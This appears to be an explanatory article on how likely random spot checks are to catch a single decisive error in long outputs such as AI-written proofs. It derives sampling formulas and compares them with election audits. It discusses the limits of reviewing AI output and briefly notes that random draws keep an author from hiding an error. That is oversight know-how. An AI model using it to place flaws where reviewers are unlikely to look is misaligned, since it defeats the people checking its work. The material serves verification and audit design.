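# The probability that random inspection catches a single or rare critical error in a long output

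## What is a spot check, and when does one error make a whole output wrong?

A spot check is an inspection of part of something, usually a random part, to judge the whole. Auditors check accounts this way, factories check batches of parts, and reviewers check proofs, research reports, computer programs and other long outputs. Spot checks are good at estimating how common a fault is, but much weaker at finding a fault that occurs once among hundreds of sound pieces and ruins the whole document. The chance that a spot check finds such a fault is its *detection probability*. It depends on how many pieces the document has, how many of them are bad, how many reviewers read, and how well they read them.

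On 6 October 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, reporting progress on 372 open problems. It withdrew three of them less than a day later. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that the cause was a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used.

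Human authors have also failed at nearly the same problem. Terasoma (2002) announced a proof of a closely related statement in *Algebraicity of cyclotomic Weil Hodge cycles* and withdrew it ten days later because of a "fatal mistake".

OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts without withdrawing them. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reports in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) that the revisions patched proofs, corrected statements, clarified assumptions and dependencies, and fixed one outdated citation. An OpenAI spokesperson told the press that the company corrects errors where it can and withdraws papers it cannot repair. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, call such repairs normal in frontier mathematics.

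### Decisive errors

A *decisive error* is an error that alone makes the whole output wrong or unusable. The sign error was decisive for all three papers that OpenAI withdrew, but the outdated citation was not decisive. A proof with a decisive error fails because it no longer gives a reason to believe the theorem, though the theorem may still be true.

It may not be clear whether an error is decisive until someone has tried to fix it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes an examination of eleven OpenAI preprints, each of which reported progress on a central problem. OSVerify, a proof-checking AI system from Liu's circle of collaborators, found a nontrivial mistake in every preprint. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions survived revision. None of the mistakes was therefore decisive, though a reader who had just found one could not have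 been sure of that.

Neither the eleven papers nor the three withdrawals give an error rate for the whole release. Nobody chose the papers at random, and the withdrawals reflect only the problems found within a day.

We can reasonably treat an error in a proof as decisive when no revision can save the main conclusion. Software already in use needs a stricter standard, because an error can cause harm before anyone fixes it. For example, a wrong comparison in a dosing program may take only a minute to fix, but the program may already have harmed a patient.

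### Why reviewers read only a part

People use spot checks because checking everything takes too much labour. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result in the release took the equivalent of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Refereeing has not sped up to match, and Liu now regards verification as the laborious step in mathematical research. Research reports in ordinary prose are also slow to check. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeepFact* that one claim can take hours to verify and one report can contain hundreds of claims.

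By Leech and colleagues' count, 42% of the results in OpenAI's release came with a complete proof that a computer had checked step by step. The rest still needed a reader to check them. OpenAI warned in the repository's description that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in the catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

A reviewer with little time can skim everything, closely read the parts where errors seem likely, or closely read a randomly chosen part. Huang and colleagues took the second approach, selecting 40 claims from each report for importance and risk and having specialists check them. This makes sense because it puts scarce expert hours where an error would do the most damage. If the reviewer's suspicions are sound, it will work better than random selection.

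When a reviewer checks only the passages that look suspicious, nobody can say how often the check works without knowing how good the suspicions are. A wrong sign can sit in a routine calculation that any experienced reader would skip on the way to the clever lemma. Random selection ignores what the reviewer knows about likely trouble, but its probability of catching an error is the same wherever the error lies. A reviewer can also combine the two approaches by reading the dozen most worrying passages in full and then sampling from the remainder. The figures for random inspection then apply only to the remainder.

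### Segments

Before counting anything, the reviewer has to divide the output into *segments*, pieces that can each be checked separately, such as a proof step, a claim or a block of code. A segment may make sense only in context. Huang and colleagues used sentences as their segments but judged each one with the full report at hand, because a sentence may be ambiguous out of context. If any part of a sentence was inconclusive or contradicted the evidence, they gave the whole sentence that label. OSVerify similarly examines one segment at a time with the whole solution available.

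How finely to divide the output is partly a matter of taste. A reviewer might divide a long proof into forty lemmas or four hundred steps. Smaller segments each take less time to check, but there are more of them, so the total work stays about the same. But the segments should take roughly equal effort to check, or a tenth of them may turn out to be a third of the work. The reviewer should also settle the division before drawing the sample, so that nobody can change the boundaries around an awkward passage afterwards.

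### Outputs that need every step and outputs that do not

Later steps in a proof depend on earlier ones. If step 200 is false, everything derived from it is unproven, even if every other step is correct. Real proofs branch and rejoin rather than forming a single chain, but an error in any step that the conclusion uses still leaves the conclusion unproven.

An error in a step that the conclusion never uses does not make the conclusion wrong, and a long output can contain many such steps. Liu reports a run of Pharos, a team of AI agents for proving theorems, that stored 273 facts its verifier had accepted but used only four in the final proof. An error in any of the others would not have affected that proof, so a reviewer who sampled at random from the full store would have spent nearly all the time checking irrelevant facts. Removing unused steps before sampling is one of the easiest ways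 to improve a spot check.

By contrast, if a survey of research on a drug reports one finding per sentence, an error about a small trial from 1994 doesn't affect the sentence about a large trial from 2015. A survey with a few false claims among hundreds is still useful for most purposes. Its reader wants to know what share of the claims is wrong, and a moderate random sample can estimate that fairly well. The same sample is much less informative for the reader of a proof, who wants to know whether there is any error at all in the steps that matter.

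Many outputs fall between the two. A report may consist of independent findings but base its recommendation on a single cost estimate. An error in that estimate is decisive for someone who will act on the recommendation but harmless to someone reading only for the history. A program may still be usable with a misspelt help message but fail completely because of one missing password check. So whether an error is decisive depends on what the output is for, and the reviewer has to settle that before counting errors.

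OpenAI's release belonged to both types, depending on whether "the output" means the whole collection or a single paper. The collection was like the survey, since three papers were removed and the other 719 stayed. But each of the three was like a proof, and one wrong sign was enough to invalidate it.

The two dependent papers failed because of a construction they had borrowed, so a reader who accepted that construction and checked only the steps built on it might have found nothing wrong. The count of segments should therefore include whatever an output borrows, unless the reviewer is willing to trust the borrowed parts.

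### Drawing the sample

An output has *N* segments, of which *K* contain a decisive error. A segment with only a minor flaw does not count towards *K*. The reviewer checks *n* of the *N* segments, and the *sampling fraction*, *f* = *n*/*N*, is the share checked. The reviewer knows *N* and chooses *n*, but does not know *K*, and the usual concern is that it is 1 rather than 0.

Reviewers usually choose segments by *random sampling without replacement*. The reviewer numbers the segments, has a computer pick *n* different numbers so that every possible set of *n* segments is equally likely, and reads those segments. In *random sampling with replacement*, each number goes back into the pool after it is drawn, so the same segment may come up again. A reviewer working alone has little reason to sample this way, since a perfect reader learns nothing from reading a segment twice. But forty referees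 who each pick one segment at random without consulting the others are sampling with replacement, because two of them may pick the same one. The arithmetic for sampling with replacement is simpler, and it gives nearly the same answers when the sample is a small part of the output.

Opening a document "at random" by hand is neither of these, because people tend to pick beginnings, displayed formulas and the pages where the file happens to open. The segments they never reach have no chance of selection.

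Reading every tenth segment from a random starting point is better because it gives each segment the same chance of being read. However, it does not make every set of segments equally likely to be chosen. This doesn't affect the chance of catching a single bad segment, but it can matter a good deal when several bad segments occur at regular intervals.

A proper random draw also helps when the output's author might want an error to stay hidden. If the reviewer makes the draw after the output is final, the author cannot know which segments the reviewer will check. Putting the error in a dull appendix doesn't make it safer, because the reviewer is as likely to draw a page from the appendix as the opening page.

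### Starting assumptions and a running example

The simplest calculation assumes that every segment is equally likely to be sampled and that the reader always recognises an error when they read the segment containing it. It also assumes that each error sits in a single segment and can be seen without checking the others.

The reviewer can make the first assumption true by drawing the sample properly at random. The other two are simplifications that later sections drop. Readers do miss errors in text they read. For example, OpenAI's internal review missed the mistakes that OSVerify later found in the eleven preprints.

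An error can also affect more than one segment. In an early draft of a proof by Liu and two co-authors about the Manin constant, a quantity in number theory, a single error affected three places and needed a fix in each. When an error shows in three segments, a random draw can find it in any of them. Other errors don't show in any single segment. If a proof uses a symbol in one sense in step 12 and in another sense in step 310, each step may look correct by itself, and only a reader who compares the two will notice.

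The example used throughout is a reviewer who reads 40 segments of a 400-segment output. The output could be a proof of 400 steps or a report of 400 claims. The reviewer might have one week to review a document that would take ten weeks to read in full.

| Symbol | Meaning | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | segments in the output | 400 |
| *K* | segments that contain a decisive error | unknown to the reviewer; 1 in the simplest case |
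| *n* | segments that the reviewer checks | 40 |
| *f* = *n*/*N* | sampling fraction | one tenth |

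## What is the chance that a random check opens the one wrong step?

If exactly one of the *N* segments contains a decisive error and a reviewer reads *n* segments at random, the chance that the reviewer opens that segment is *n*/*N*. In the running example this is 40/400, or 10%, so the reviewer never sees the error in 90% of such checks.

### Deriving the result

By symmetry, each of the 400 segments has the same chance *p* of being in the random sample. These chances add up to the average number of segments in the sample. The sample always has 40 segments, so 400*p* = 40 and *p* is one tenth. The wrong segment is one of the 400, so its chance is also one tenth.

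Counting the possible samples gives the same answer. Suppose an output has only four segments and the reviewer reads two. There are six possible pairs (1-2, 1-3, 1-4, 2-3, 2-4 and 3-4), all equally likely. If the error is in segment 3, three of the six pairs contain it, and 3/6 equals 2/4. For the general case, write C(*N*, *n*) for the number of ways to choose *n* segments from *N*. A sample that contains the wrong segment consists of that segment and *n* − 1 of the other *N* − 1, so the chance is

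C(*N* − 1, *n* − 1) / C(*N*, *n*) = *n*/*N*.

We can also calculate the chance of missing the error one segment at a time, as Rivest (2006) does in *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit*, a paper about checking election results. The first segment the reviewer opens is sound with probability 399/400. If it is, the second is sound with probability 398/399, and so on down to 360/361 for the fortieth. The product of these fractions is 360/400, because all the other numerators and denominators cancel.

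For a 95% chance of finding a single error, the reviewer has to read 95% of the output, or 380 of the 400 segments. Rivest's tables likewise give 95 objects out of 100, 190 out of 200 and 475 out of 500. Rivest notes that an auditor would have to test every object to be sure of detecting any fraud.

Each extra segment checked adds a quarter of a percentage point to the reviewer's chance of finding the wrong step, whether it is the 41st or the 400th. In an opinion poll, the first few hundred answers provide most of the precision and later ones add little. Someone used to polls may therefore expect far too much from a 10% sample of a proof.

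### What changes the chance and what does not

Dividing the output into smaller or larger segments doesn't change the chance. If the reviewer splits each of the 400 steps into ten lines, there are 4,000 segments, and reading 400 of them takes as long as reading 40 steps did. The chance is still 10%, as it is if the reviewer groups the steps into 40 lemmas of equal length and reads four. Very fine division can make the error harder to catch, because a wrong inference may have its premise on one line and its conclusion on the next, and neither line looks wrong without the other.

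Election auditors can save work by checking smaller pieces, which Rivest credits Andrew Neff with showing earlier. A fraudster has to alter a certain share of the votes to change a result. If auditors check single ballots instead of whole precincts, there are many more bad pieces to find, so a sample that takes much less work is likely to include one. Reviewers don't get this benefit when a proof's only error is one wrong sign, because the error stays in one piece however finely they divide the proof.

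If the reviewer's time is fixed, the chance falls as the output gets longer. Checking 40 random segments gives a 10% chance of opening the wrong step when the output has 400 segments, and a 1% chance when it has 4,000.

| Segments in the output | Chance from reading 40 | Segments to read for 10% | Segments to read for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 10 | 95 |
| 400 | 10% | 40 | 380 |
| 4,000 | 1% | 400 | 3,800 |

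This may seem to contradict the familiar fact that a pollster needs about the same sample for a large country as for a small one. Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, explain that fact with well-mixed sand. If a given fraction of the grains is black, a handful will probably include a black grain, whether it comes from a cup or a beach. But a single wrong step is like a single black grain, and a handful from a beach will almost certainly miss it. As the output grows, the fraction of bad segments shrinks, so the sample has to grow in proportion. (The next section deals with several errors, where the arithmetic is kinder.)

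Aslam and colleagues also criticise laws that fix the percentage of precincts to audit, such as California's 1% rule, because the confidence they provide varies with the amount of fraud. If only one precinct is bad, a 1% audit has about a 1% chance of finding it, however many precincts there are. Similarly, a reviewer who always checks a random tenth of an output has a 10% chance of finding a single error, whatever the output's length.

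### Drawing with replacement

All of this assumes that the reviewer never draws the same segment twice. If each draw comes from the full set of 400, it misses the wrong segment with probability 399/400, whatever came before. The chance that *n* draws find the error is then

1 − (1 − 1/*N*)^*n*.

When segments are drawn with replacement, 40 draws from 400 segments have a 9.5% chance of finding the error, only slightly below the 10% chance without replacement. The gap grows as more draws repeat earlier ones. After 400 draws the chance is only 63%, and reaching 95% takes about 1,197 draws, nearly three times the number of segments.

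For a single error, the detection probability is the average number of different segments the reviewer opens, divided by *N*. Rivest estimates that a sample with as many draws as there are objects covers only about 63.2% of them on average, or about 253 of the 400 segments, because the other draws are repeats. After 1,197 draws, the average is 380 different segments, the same number that a reviewer sampling without replacement needs to open for a 95% chance of catching the error.

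Aslam and colleagues say that nobody would sample with replacement in a real election audit, but uncoordinated reviewers waste effort in much the same way, by rereading segments that others have already checked. Suppose ten reviewers each read their own random sample of 40 segments from a 400-segment document. Each has a 90% chance of missing the error, so all ten miss it with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. Together they have read 400 segments' worth of text for about a 65% chance of catching the error. If they had split the document between them, the same amount of reading would have covered every segment.

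### Why no rule can guarantee more than *n*/*N*

If every sound segment looks the same whether or not there is an error elsewhere, no way of choosing segments can guarantee a better chance of finding the error than the *n*/*N* of a random draw. This holds even if the reviewer chooses each segment based on the previous ones or mixes random choices with fixed ones.

To prove this, take any rule that reads at most *n* segments and apply it to an output in which every segment looks sound. Let *p*₁ be the probability that the rule opens segment 1, *p*₂ the probability that it opens segment 2, and so on up to *p*_*N*. The sum of these probabilities is the average number of different segments that the rule opens. Since it never opens more than *n*,

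*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*_*N* ≤ *n*.

There are *N* terms, so they can't all be greater than *n*/*N*. At least one position *i* has *p*ᵢ ≤ *n*/*N*.

Now put the error at position *i* and leave everything else unchanged. Until the reviewer opens segment *i*, every segment read is the same as in the sound output, so the reviewer makes the same choices with the same probabilities. The chance of opening segment *i* is therefore still *p*ᵢ, which is at most *n*/*N*. Adapting the choices to earlier results doesn't help because those results are all "no error" until the reviewer finds the error.

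In the running example, a reviewer who always reads the first 20 and last 20 segments will never open the other 360. If the error is equally likely to be anywhere, this method finds it 10% of the time, the same as a random draw of 40 segments. Random sampling is better when the reviewer can't assume this, because it gives a 10% chance of opening the wrong segment wherever it is. No rule for choosing 40 segments can give more than 10% at every position, since the probabilities of opening each of the 400 segments must add up to 40.

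The argument also limits how reliably a reviewer can judge whether an output is sound. The survey *Complexity Measures and Decision Tree* gives a general version due to the computer scientist Noam Nisan. Suppose a reviewer must judge correctly at least two thirds of the time, whether the output is sound or has a single error. The reviewer can then call the sound output flawed at most a third of the time, but must call the flawed one flawed at least two thirds of the time. The two verdicts can differ only when the reviewer opens the wrong step, so the reviewer must open each step with probability at least one third. For an output of 400 steps, that takes at least 134 readings.

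The Chinese University of Hong Kong's *Computational Complexity Lecture 8* (2016) proves that a stricter standard, at most a 25% chance of a wrong verdict whether or not an item is marked, requires reading at least half the items, or 200 segments here. The proof places the single marked item at random among *N* items and shows that reading *q* of them changes the verdict with probability at most *q*/*N*.

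### When a reader can do better

The proof assumes that the sound segments contain no clues to where the error is. A reader can beat *n*/*N* only if some feature of the segments, such as their difficulty, position or wording, helps to locate the error. The best strategy is then to read the segments most likely to contain the error, and the detection probability is the sum of those segments' probabilities of containing it.

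Suppose that 100 of the 400 steps are hard and 300 are routine. The table compares three ways of choosing 40 steps to read, with random selection within each group. In one case, the single error has a 60% chance of being in a hard step. In the other, the reviewer is wrong to suspect the hard steps, and the chance is only 10%.

| Steps read | Error in a hard step 60% of the time | Error in a hard step 10% of the time | Chance at the least-covered position |
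|---|---|---|---|
| 40 from all 400 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 40 hard steps | 24% | 4% | 0% |
| 30 hard, 10 routine | 19% | 6% | 3% |

Concentrating on the hard steps improves on random checking only if they contain the error more than a quarter of the time, because they make up a quarter of the output. If they contain it less often than that, the reviewer is more likely to catch the error by choosing steps at random.

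Reading time also matters when steps differ in length. *A review of minimum cost box searching games* (2025) covers the problem of finding an object hidden in one of several boxes. If the searcher knows the chance for each box and never overlooks the object, the search is shortest on average when the searcher opens boxes in order of probability divided by search time, highest first. Richard Bellman found this rule in 1957. Under it, a step that has a 1% chance of containing the error and takes ten minutes to check should come after a step that has a 0.5% chance and takes two minutes.

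It is less clear how much information real proofs give about where their errors lie. Yang, Tazwar and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?*, asked four AI models to prove performance guarantees for route-planning algorithms in 34 research-level tasks. Averaged across the models, the first error came between 24% and 31% of the way through the proof, depending on how much help the models had. These averages alone don't establish that reviewers should concentrate on the early pages.

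However, these proofs usually had more than one error. Without extra help, the models made nearly 500 errors in 136 attempts, or between three and four per attempt. If three errors fall at random places in a proof, the first is on average a quarter of the way through. If there are four, the first is on average a fifth of the way through. The first error could therefore come early mostly because there are several, so its position is weak evidence about where a lone error would be.

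*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that steps can contain clues to whether they are wrong. The researchers gave AI models 350 olympiad-level proofs and asked them to identify the first wrong step in each or say that the proof was correct. GPT-5.4 gave exactly the right answer for 72% of the proofs. With the FaithSieve method, which breaks steps into smaller inferences and checks some of them with the proof-checking language Lean, it was right for 81%.

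Checking every inference in Lean would take too many resources, so FaithSieve first uses a model to give each one a risk score between 0 and 1. It then picks the earliest inference that scores above 0.6, adds a few just before it, and examines that group closely. More than 80% of the scores fall below 0.2 or above 0.8, so the model usually rates an inference as clearly low-risk or clearly high-risk.

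This doesn't break the *n*/*N* limit, because the model has to process every inference to score it. The method reduces the number of demanding checks, but it can't evaluate an unopened step. The proofs also came from GPT-4o, a much older model, and mistakes by stronger models may be harder to spot.

At the other extreme, some errors leave no trace outside the step itself. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that one wrong assertion can leave the rest of an argument locally valid, with the error "completely invisible at the surface level". The surrounding steps won't look strange to a reviewer, because they are correct deductions from a false statement. If nothing else marks the bad step, the best chance of finding it that the reviewer can guarantee is *n*/*N*.

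### Searching for an error that must be there

Sometimes the reviewer knows there is an error but not where it is. A program may have failed a test, or someone may have found a counterexample to the theorem. The reviewer then keeps reading until they find it.

If there is one error and the reviewer reads in random order without repeats, the error is equally likely to come first, second, or at any later place up to *N*. The average number of segments read is therefore

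(1 + 2 + … + *N*)/*N* = (*N* + 1)/2,

which is 200.5 for 400 segments. Brânzei, Paparas and Recker (2020), in *Searching, Sorting, and Cake Cutting in Rounds*, prove that no search can guarantee a lower average for every possible position, if the searcher has to open the bad segment before naming it. Drawing with replacement would double the average to 400.

Brânzei and colleagues also calculate how much a team reads when it works in batches. A team that splits *N* segments into *k* equal batches, and finishes each batch before looking at the results, reads about *N*(*k* + 1)/(2*k*) segments on average. With ten batches of 40, the average is 220 segments, only slightly more than when reading one at a time. With two batches of 200, it is 300.

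The search is much shorter if each check also shows whether the error is earlier or later. Suppose a ledger of 400 entries has a running total, one entry is wrong, and the reviewer can get the correct total at any point from another source. If the total after entry 200 is right, the error comes later, and if it is wrong, the error is in the first half. Halving the range each time finds the wrong entry in at most nine checks. A proof rarely allows this, because confirming that step 200 follows from step 199 doesn't show whether the wrong step comes earlier or later.

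## How does the chance grow with several errors, and how large must the sample be?

When *K* of an output's *N* segments contain a decisive error, a reviewer who reads *n* segments at random opens at least one of the bad ones with probability

1 − C(*N* − *K*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*).

In the running example, this chance is 10% for one bad segment and 65.6% for ten. To have a 95% chance, the reviewer has to read 380 segments if one is bad, but only 103 if ten are.

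### Deriving the formula

The chance that the reviewer catches at least one error is 1 minus the chance of missing them all. There are C(*N*, *n*) possible samples, all equally likely. Of these, C(*N* − *K*, *n*) contain only segments from the *N* − *K* sound ones and so miss every error. The chance of a miss is therefore C(*N* − *K*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*).

If segments 3 and 4 of the four-segment output are both bad and the reviewer again reads two segments at random, only one of the six possible pairs, segments 1 and 2, avoids both errors. The reviewer therefore misses both errors with probability 1/6 and catches at least one with probability 5/6, compared with 1/2 when only segment 3 was bad.

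We can also follow the reviewer from one segment to the next. With ten bad segments among 400, the first segment opened is sound with probability 390/400. If it is, 389 of the remaining 399 are sound, and so on for 40 factors:

(390/400) × (389/399) × … × (351/361) = 0.344.

There is a shorter product, with one factor for each error instead of one for each segment read. Imagine that the reviewer has already picked the 40 segments and that the ten errors then fall at random on ten different segments. The first error lands outside the sample with probability 360/400, the second with probability 359/399, and so on:

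(360/400) × (359/399) × … × (351/391) = 0.344.

Aslam and colleagues call this a duality. Written out in factorials, both products equal

(*N* − *K*)! (*N* − *n*)! / (*N*! (*N* − *K* − *n*)!),

and swapping *K* and *n* leaves this unchanged. So reading 40 segments when 10 are bad is exactly as likely to turn up an error as reading 10 segments when 40 are bad.

The shorter product doesn't assume that real errors fall at random. The reviewer's draw supplies all the randomness, so the errors can be anywhere.

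The table applies the formula to the running example. The last column is for a reviewer who keeps reading past 40, in random order, until they find the first error.

| Bad segments (*K*) | Average number among the 40 read | Chance of opening at least one | Average number read to reach the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10.0% | 200.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 19.0% | 133.7 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 41.1% | 66.8 |
| 10 | 1 | 65.6% | 36.5 |
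| 20 | 2 | 88.5% | 19.1 |

Someone who reads a tenth of an output with ten errors might expect to find one of them. That is right on average, but 34% of such samples contain no error at all. Another 39% contain exactly one, 20% contain two and 7% contain three or more. (Statisticians call this pattern the *hypergeometric distribution*. It describes the number of bad segments in a random sample drawn without replacement.)

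Each extra error adds less to the detection probability than the one before, because it only helps when the reviewer has missed all the others. The first error adds 10 percentage points, the tenth adds 3.9 and the twentieth adds 1.4.

The last column of the table follows from symmetry. In a random reading order, the *K* bad segments split the sound ones into *K* + 1 runs: one before the first error, one after the last, and the rest in between. All the runs have the same average length, (*N* − *K*)/(*K* + 1). The first error comes one place after the first run, so its average position is (*N* + 1)/(*K* + 1).

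By the same argument, the last of ten errors turns up after 364.5 segments on average. A reviewer can therefore find one of the ten fairly quickly, but finding them all takes nearly as long as reading the whole output. If an author fixes errors as the reviewer finds them, each repair makes the next error harder to find, and the odds of finding the last one are the same as for a single error.

The AI-written proofs about route planning in the previous section had between three and four errors each. If a 400-step proof had three decisive errors in separate steps, a random check of 40 steps would have a 27% chance of including at least one of them. With four, the chance would be 34%. So a 10% check will usually miss every decisive error, even in a proof that has several.

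### Why the segments should be drawn one by one

Giving every segment the same chance of selection is enough when there is a single error, but with several errors it also matters which segments the reviewer tends to pick together.

Suppose the reviewer divides the 400 segments into ten blocks of 40 consecutive segments and reads one whole block, chosen at random. Each segment still has a one-in-ten chance of being read. But the reviewer has a 10% chance of finding any errors if all ten are in the same block, and is certain to find one if each block contains one. Drawing 40 segments individually at random gives a 65.6% chance of finding at least one error in both cases.

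Reading every tenth segment from a random start has the opposite weakness. It is certain to include one segment from any run of ten consecutive bad segments, but has only a 10% chance of catching any of ten errors spaced exactly ten segments apart. Because one misunderstood definition may cause errors throughout a page, errors in real documents can easily bunch together, so reading a single block is usually the worse choice.

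### Three simpler formulas

The exact formula is tedious to calculate by hand, so three approximations are common. For 40 segments read from an output with ten bad ones, they give 65.1%, 63.7% and 63.2%, compared with the exact 65.6%.

The first is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*K*, where *f* is the sampling fraction. It assumes that each error independently has chance *f* of being in the sample. The errors aren't quite independent, because when one falls outside the sample, fewer unsampled places remain and the next error is slightly more likely to be inside.

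The second is the binomial formula, 1 − (1 − *K*/*N*)^*n*. It assumes each draw has the same chance *K*/*N* of hitting an error, which is true when sampling with replacement. The third is the Poisson formula, 1 − e^(−*nK*/*N*), which uses only the average number of bad segments in the sample.

| Check | Exact | 1 − (1 − *f*)^*K* | Binomial | Poisson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 400 read, 10 bad | 65.6% | 65.1% | 63.7% | 63.2% |
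| 380 of 400 read, 1 bad | 95.0% | 95.0% | 61.4% | 61.3% |
| 4 of 400 read, 200 bad | 93.8% | 86.6% | 93.8% | 86.5% |
| 40 of 4,000 read, 40 bad | 33.2% | 33.1% | 33.1% | 33.0% |

The first formula is accurate for any sample size, as long as the bad segments are a small share of the output. The binomial works for any number of bad segments, but the sample must be a small share of the output. The Poisson formula is accurate only when both shares are small. The first formula is the best choice for a reviewer worried about a handful of errors in a long proof, and it is exact for a single error.

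None of the three ever overstates the chance of finding an error, so a reviewer who uses them to plan a check will read enough, and possibly more than necessary.

The binomial formula uses the error rate rather than *N*, so it works when *N* is unknown. For example, *Baseline molecular surveillance of monkeypox virus in wildlife and exotic animals* applied it to 1,248 stored samples from animals across Thailand. If one animal in a thousand had carried the virus, a random sample of that size would have had a 71% chance of including a carrier.

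For short outputs, the exact formula is worth using. *Sample Sizes for Confidence Limits for Reliability* (Darby, 2010) calculates how many nuclear weapons the United States would have to test as its stockpile shrank. If 5% of the weapons are defective, a 90% chance of finding a defective one requires 37 tests for a stockpile of 100 and 18 for a stockpile of 20. The binomial formula gives 45 tests for both, more than twice the number of weapons in the smaller stockpile.

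Darby also found that one of two methods in use at Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, gave samples that were too small because it in effect assumed one more defective weapon than there was. For the stockpile of 20, which has one defective weapon, it gave 14 tests instead of 18, lowering the chance of including that weapon from 90% to 70%. For the stockpile of 100, which has five, it gave 32 tests, which have an 86% chance of including at least one. Miscounting by one has a large effect when only one weapon is defective, but the effect soon becomes small as the number of defective weapons grows.

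### How many segments to read

Usually the reviewer wants to know how many segments to read to have a desired chance *c* of finding an error. The answer also depends on *K*, which the reviewer doesn't know, so the reviewer has to choose the smallest number of bad segments the check should be able to catch.

By the *rule of three*, a 95% chance of catching at least one bad segment takes about 3*N*/*K* draws with replacement, enough to expect three bad segments among them. The chance that *n* draws all miss is (1 − *K*/*N*)^*n*, which should be at most 0.05. In natural logarithms, this means that *n* × ln(1 − *K*/*N*) should be at most ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *K*/*N* is small, ln(1 − *K*/*N*) is close to −*K*/*N*, so *n* × *K*/*N* has to be at least about 3.

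For a 99% chance, the 3 becomes 4.6. Rivest suggests rounding this up and calling it the "Rule of Five", because that is easier to remember.

With ten bad segments among 400, the rule of three gives 120 draws. The rule allows repeated draws, so a reviewer who never draws the same segment twice needs somewhat fewer. Rivest corrects for this by using the expected number of different segments in those draws, which is about *N*(1 − e^(−3/*K*)), or 104 here. The true minimum is 103. Rivest had no proof that the correction always worked, but tested it for every *N* up to 5,000. It was at most four segments too high, and occasionally one too low, but only for *K* = 1.

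A year later, Aslam, Popa and Rivest published a better formula and proved how accurate it is:

*n* = (*N* − (*K* − 1)/2) × (1 − (1 − *c*)^(1/*K*)), rounded up.

For *N* = 400, *K* = 10 and *c* = 0.95, the first bracket is 395.5 and the second is 0.2589. Their product is 102.4, so the reviewer should read 103 segments.

The proof starts from the shorter product, whose *K* factors are 1 − *n*/*N*, 1 − *n*/(*N* − 1), and so on down to 1 − *n*/(*N* − *K* + 1). A product of *K* positive numbers is never greater than their average raised to the power *K*. The average of these factors is in turn no greater than 1 − *n*/(*N* − (*K* − 1)/2), where *N* − (*K* − 1)/2 is the average of the *K* denominators. The chance of a miss is therefore at most

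(1 − *n*/(*N* − (*K* − 1)/2))^*K*.

Setting this equal to 1 − *c* and solving for *n* gives the formula. The true chance of a miss is never higher than this, so the formula never gives too small a sample.

Aslam and colleagues also proved that, for any *c* up to 99.75%, the formula overestimates the required number of segments by at most three, whatever *N* and *K* are. In their tests on outputs of up to 10,000 objects, with *c* up to 99%, the excess was never more than one. In the running example, the formula gives exactly the right number in every row of the table below.

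| Bad segments (*K*) | Rule of three, draws with replacement for 95% | Segments to read for 95% | Segments to read for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 380 | 396 |
| 2 | 600 | 311 | 360 |
| 5 | 240 | 180 | 240 |
| 10 | 120 | 103 | 146 |
| 20 | 60 | 55 | 81 |

The rule of three gives a good first guess in the bottom two rows. For one or two errors, it is useless to a reviewer working alone because it gives a sample size larger than the number of segments.

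A second error reduces the required sample by 69 segments, but the reviewer still has to read about three quarters of the output. It takes ten errors to bring the sample down to about a quarter of the output. A reviewer who has time for only 40 segments has a 95% chance of finding an error only if at least 28 of the 400 segments contain errors.

If there are several errors, accepting a lower chance of finding one greatly reduces the number of segments to check. With ten bad segments, the reviewer needs to check 27 segments for a 50% chance of finding at least one, about a quarter of the number needed for a 95% chance. With one bad segment, a 50% chance still requires checking 200.

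### Election audits

Election auditors have worked out in some detail how to choose *K*. In many elections, voters mark paper ballots and machines count them. Auditors then pick some precincts at random and count their paper ballots by hand to check whether the machine totals are wrong in enough precincts to have changed the winner.

The margin of victory determines how many precincts a fraudster would have to alter to change the outcome. Suppose the declared winner led by 1% of the votes in a county with 400 precincts of equal size. Aslam and colleagues use a method from Kathy Dopp and Frank Stenger, who assume that a fraudster wouldn't dare change more than 20% of the votes in any one precinct. Moving a vote from one candidate to the other changes the gap by two votes, so each altered precinct can change the gap by at most 40% of a precinct's votes. The 1% lead equals four precincts' worth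 of votes, so the fraudster has to alter at least 4/0.4 = 10 precincts.

More generally, if the margin is *m* and the fraudster changes at most a share *s* of the votes in a precinct, then

*K* = *mN*/(2*s*),

which is 2.5*mN* when *s* is 20%. Auditors in the 400-precinct county can then use the same numbers as the reviewer. For a 1% lead, they have to count 103 precincts by hand to have a 95% chance of finding a bad one if fraud changed the result. A 2% lead takes 55 precincts and a 10% lead takes only 11. But if the lead is 0.1%, a single altered precinct could be enough, and the auditors have to count 380.

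These figures depend heavily on the 20% assumption. If a fraudster would risk changing 40% of the votes in a precinct, five precincts would be enough to overturn the 1% lead, and the auditors would need to count 180 instead of 103. The calculation also assumes that all precincts are the same size, but a fraudster could pick the largest ones and alter fewer of them.

The rule of three also shows when a 1% audit, like the one California law requires, is large enough. The sample of 0.01*N* must be at least 3*N*/*K*, and *N* cancels to leave *K* ≥ 300. Rivest concludes that a 1% audit is adequate only if about 300 or more precincts are bad.

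In a state with 10,000 precincts, it takes 300 bad precincts to overturn a lead of 1.2%, so a 1% audit is enough for any wider margin. In the county with 400 precincts, a 1% audit checks only four. By the exact formula, 211 precincts must be bad for the audit to have a 95% chance of detecting the fraud, and that many could overturn a lead of 21%. The law is therefore adequate for most elections in a large state, but nearly useless for a close election in a small county.

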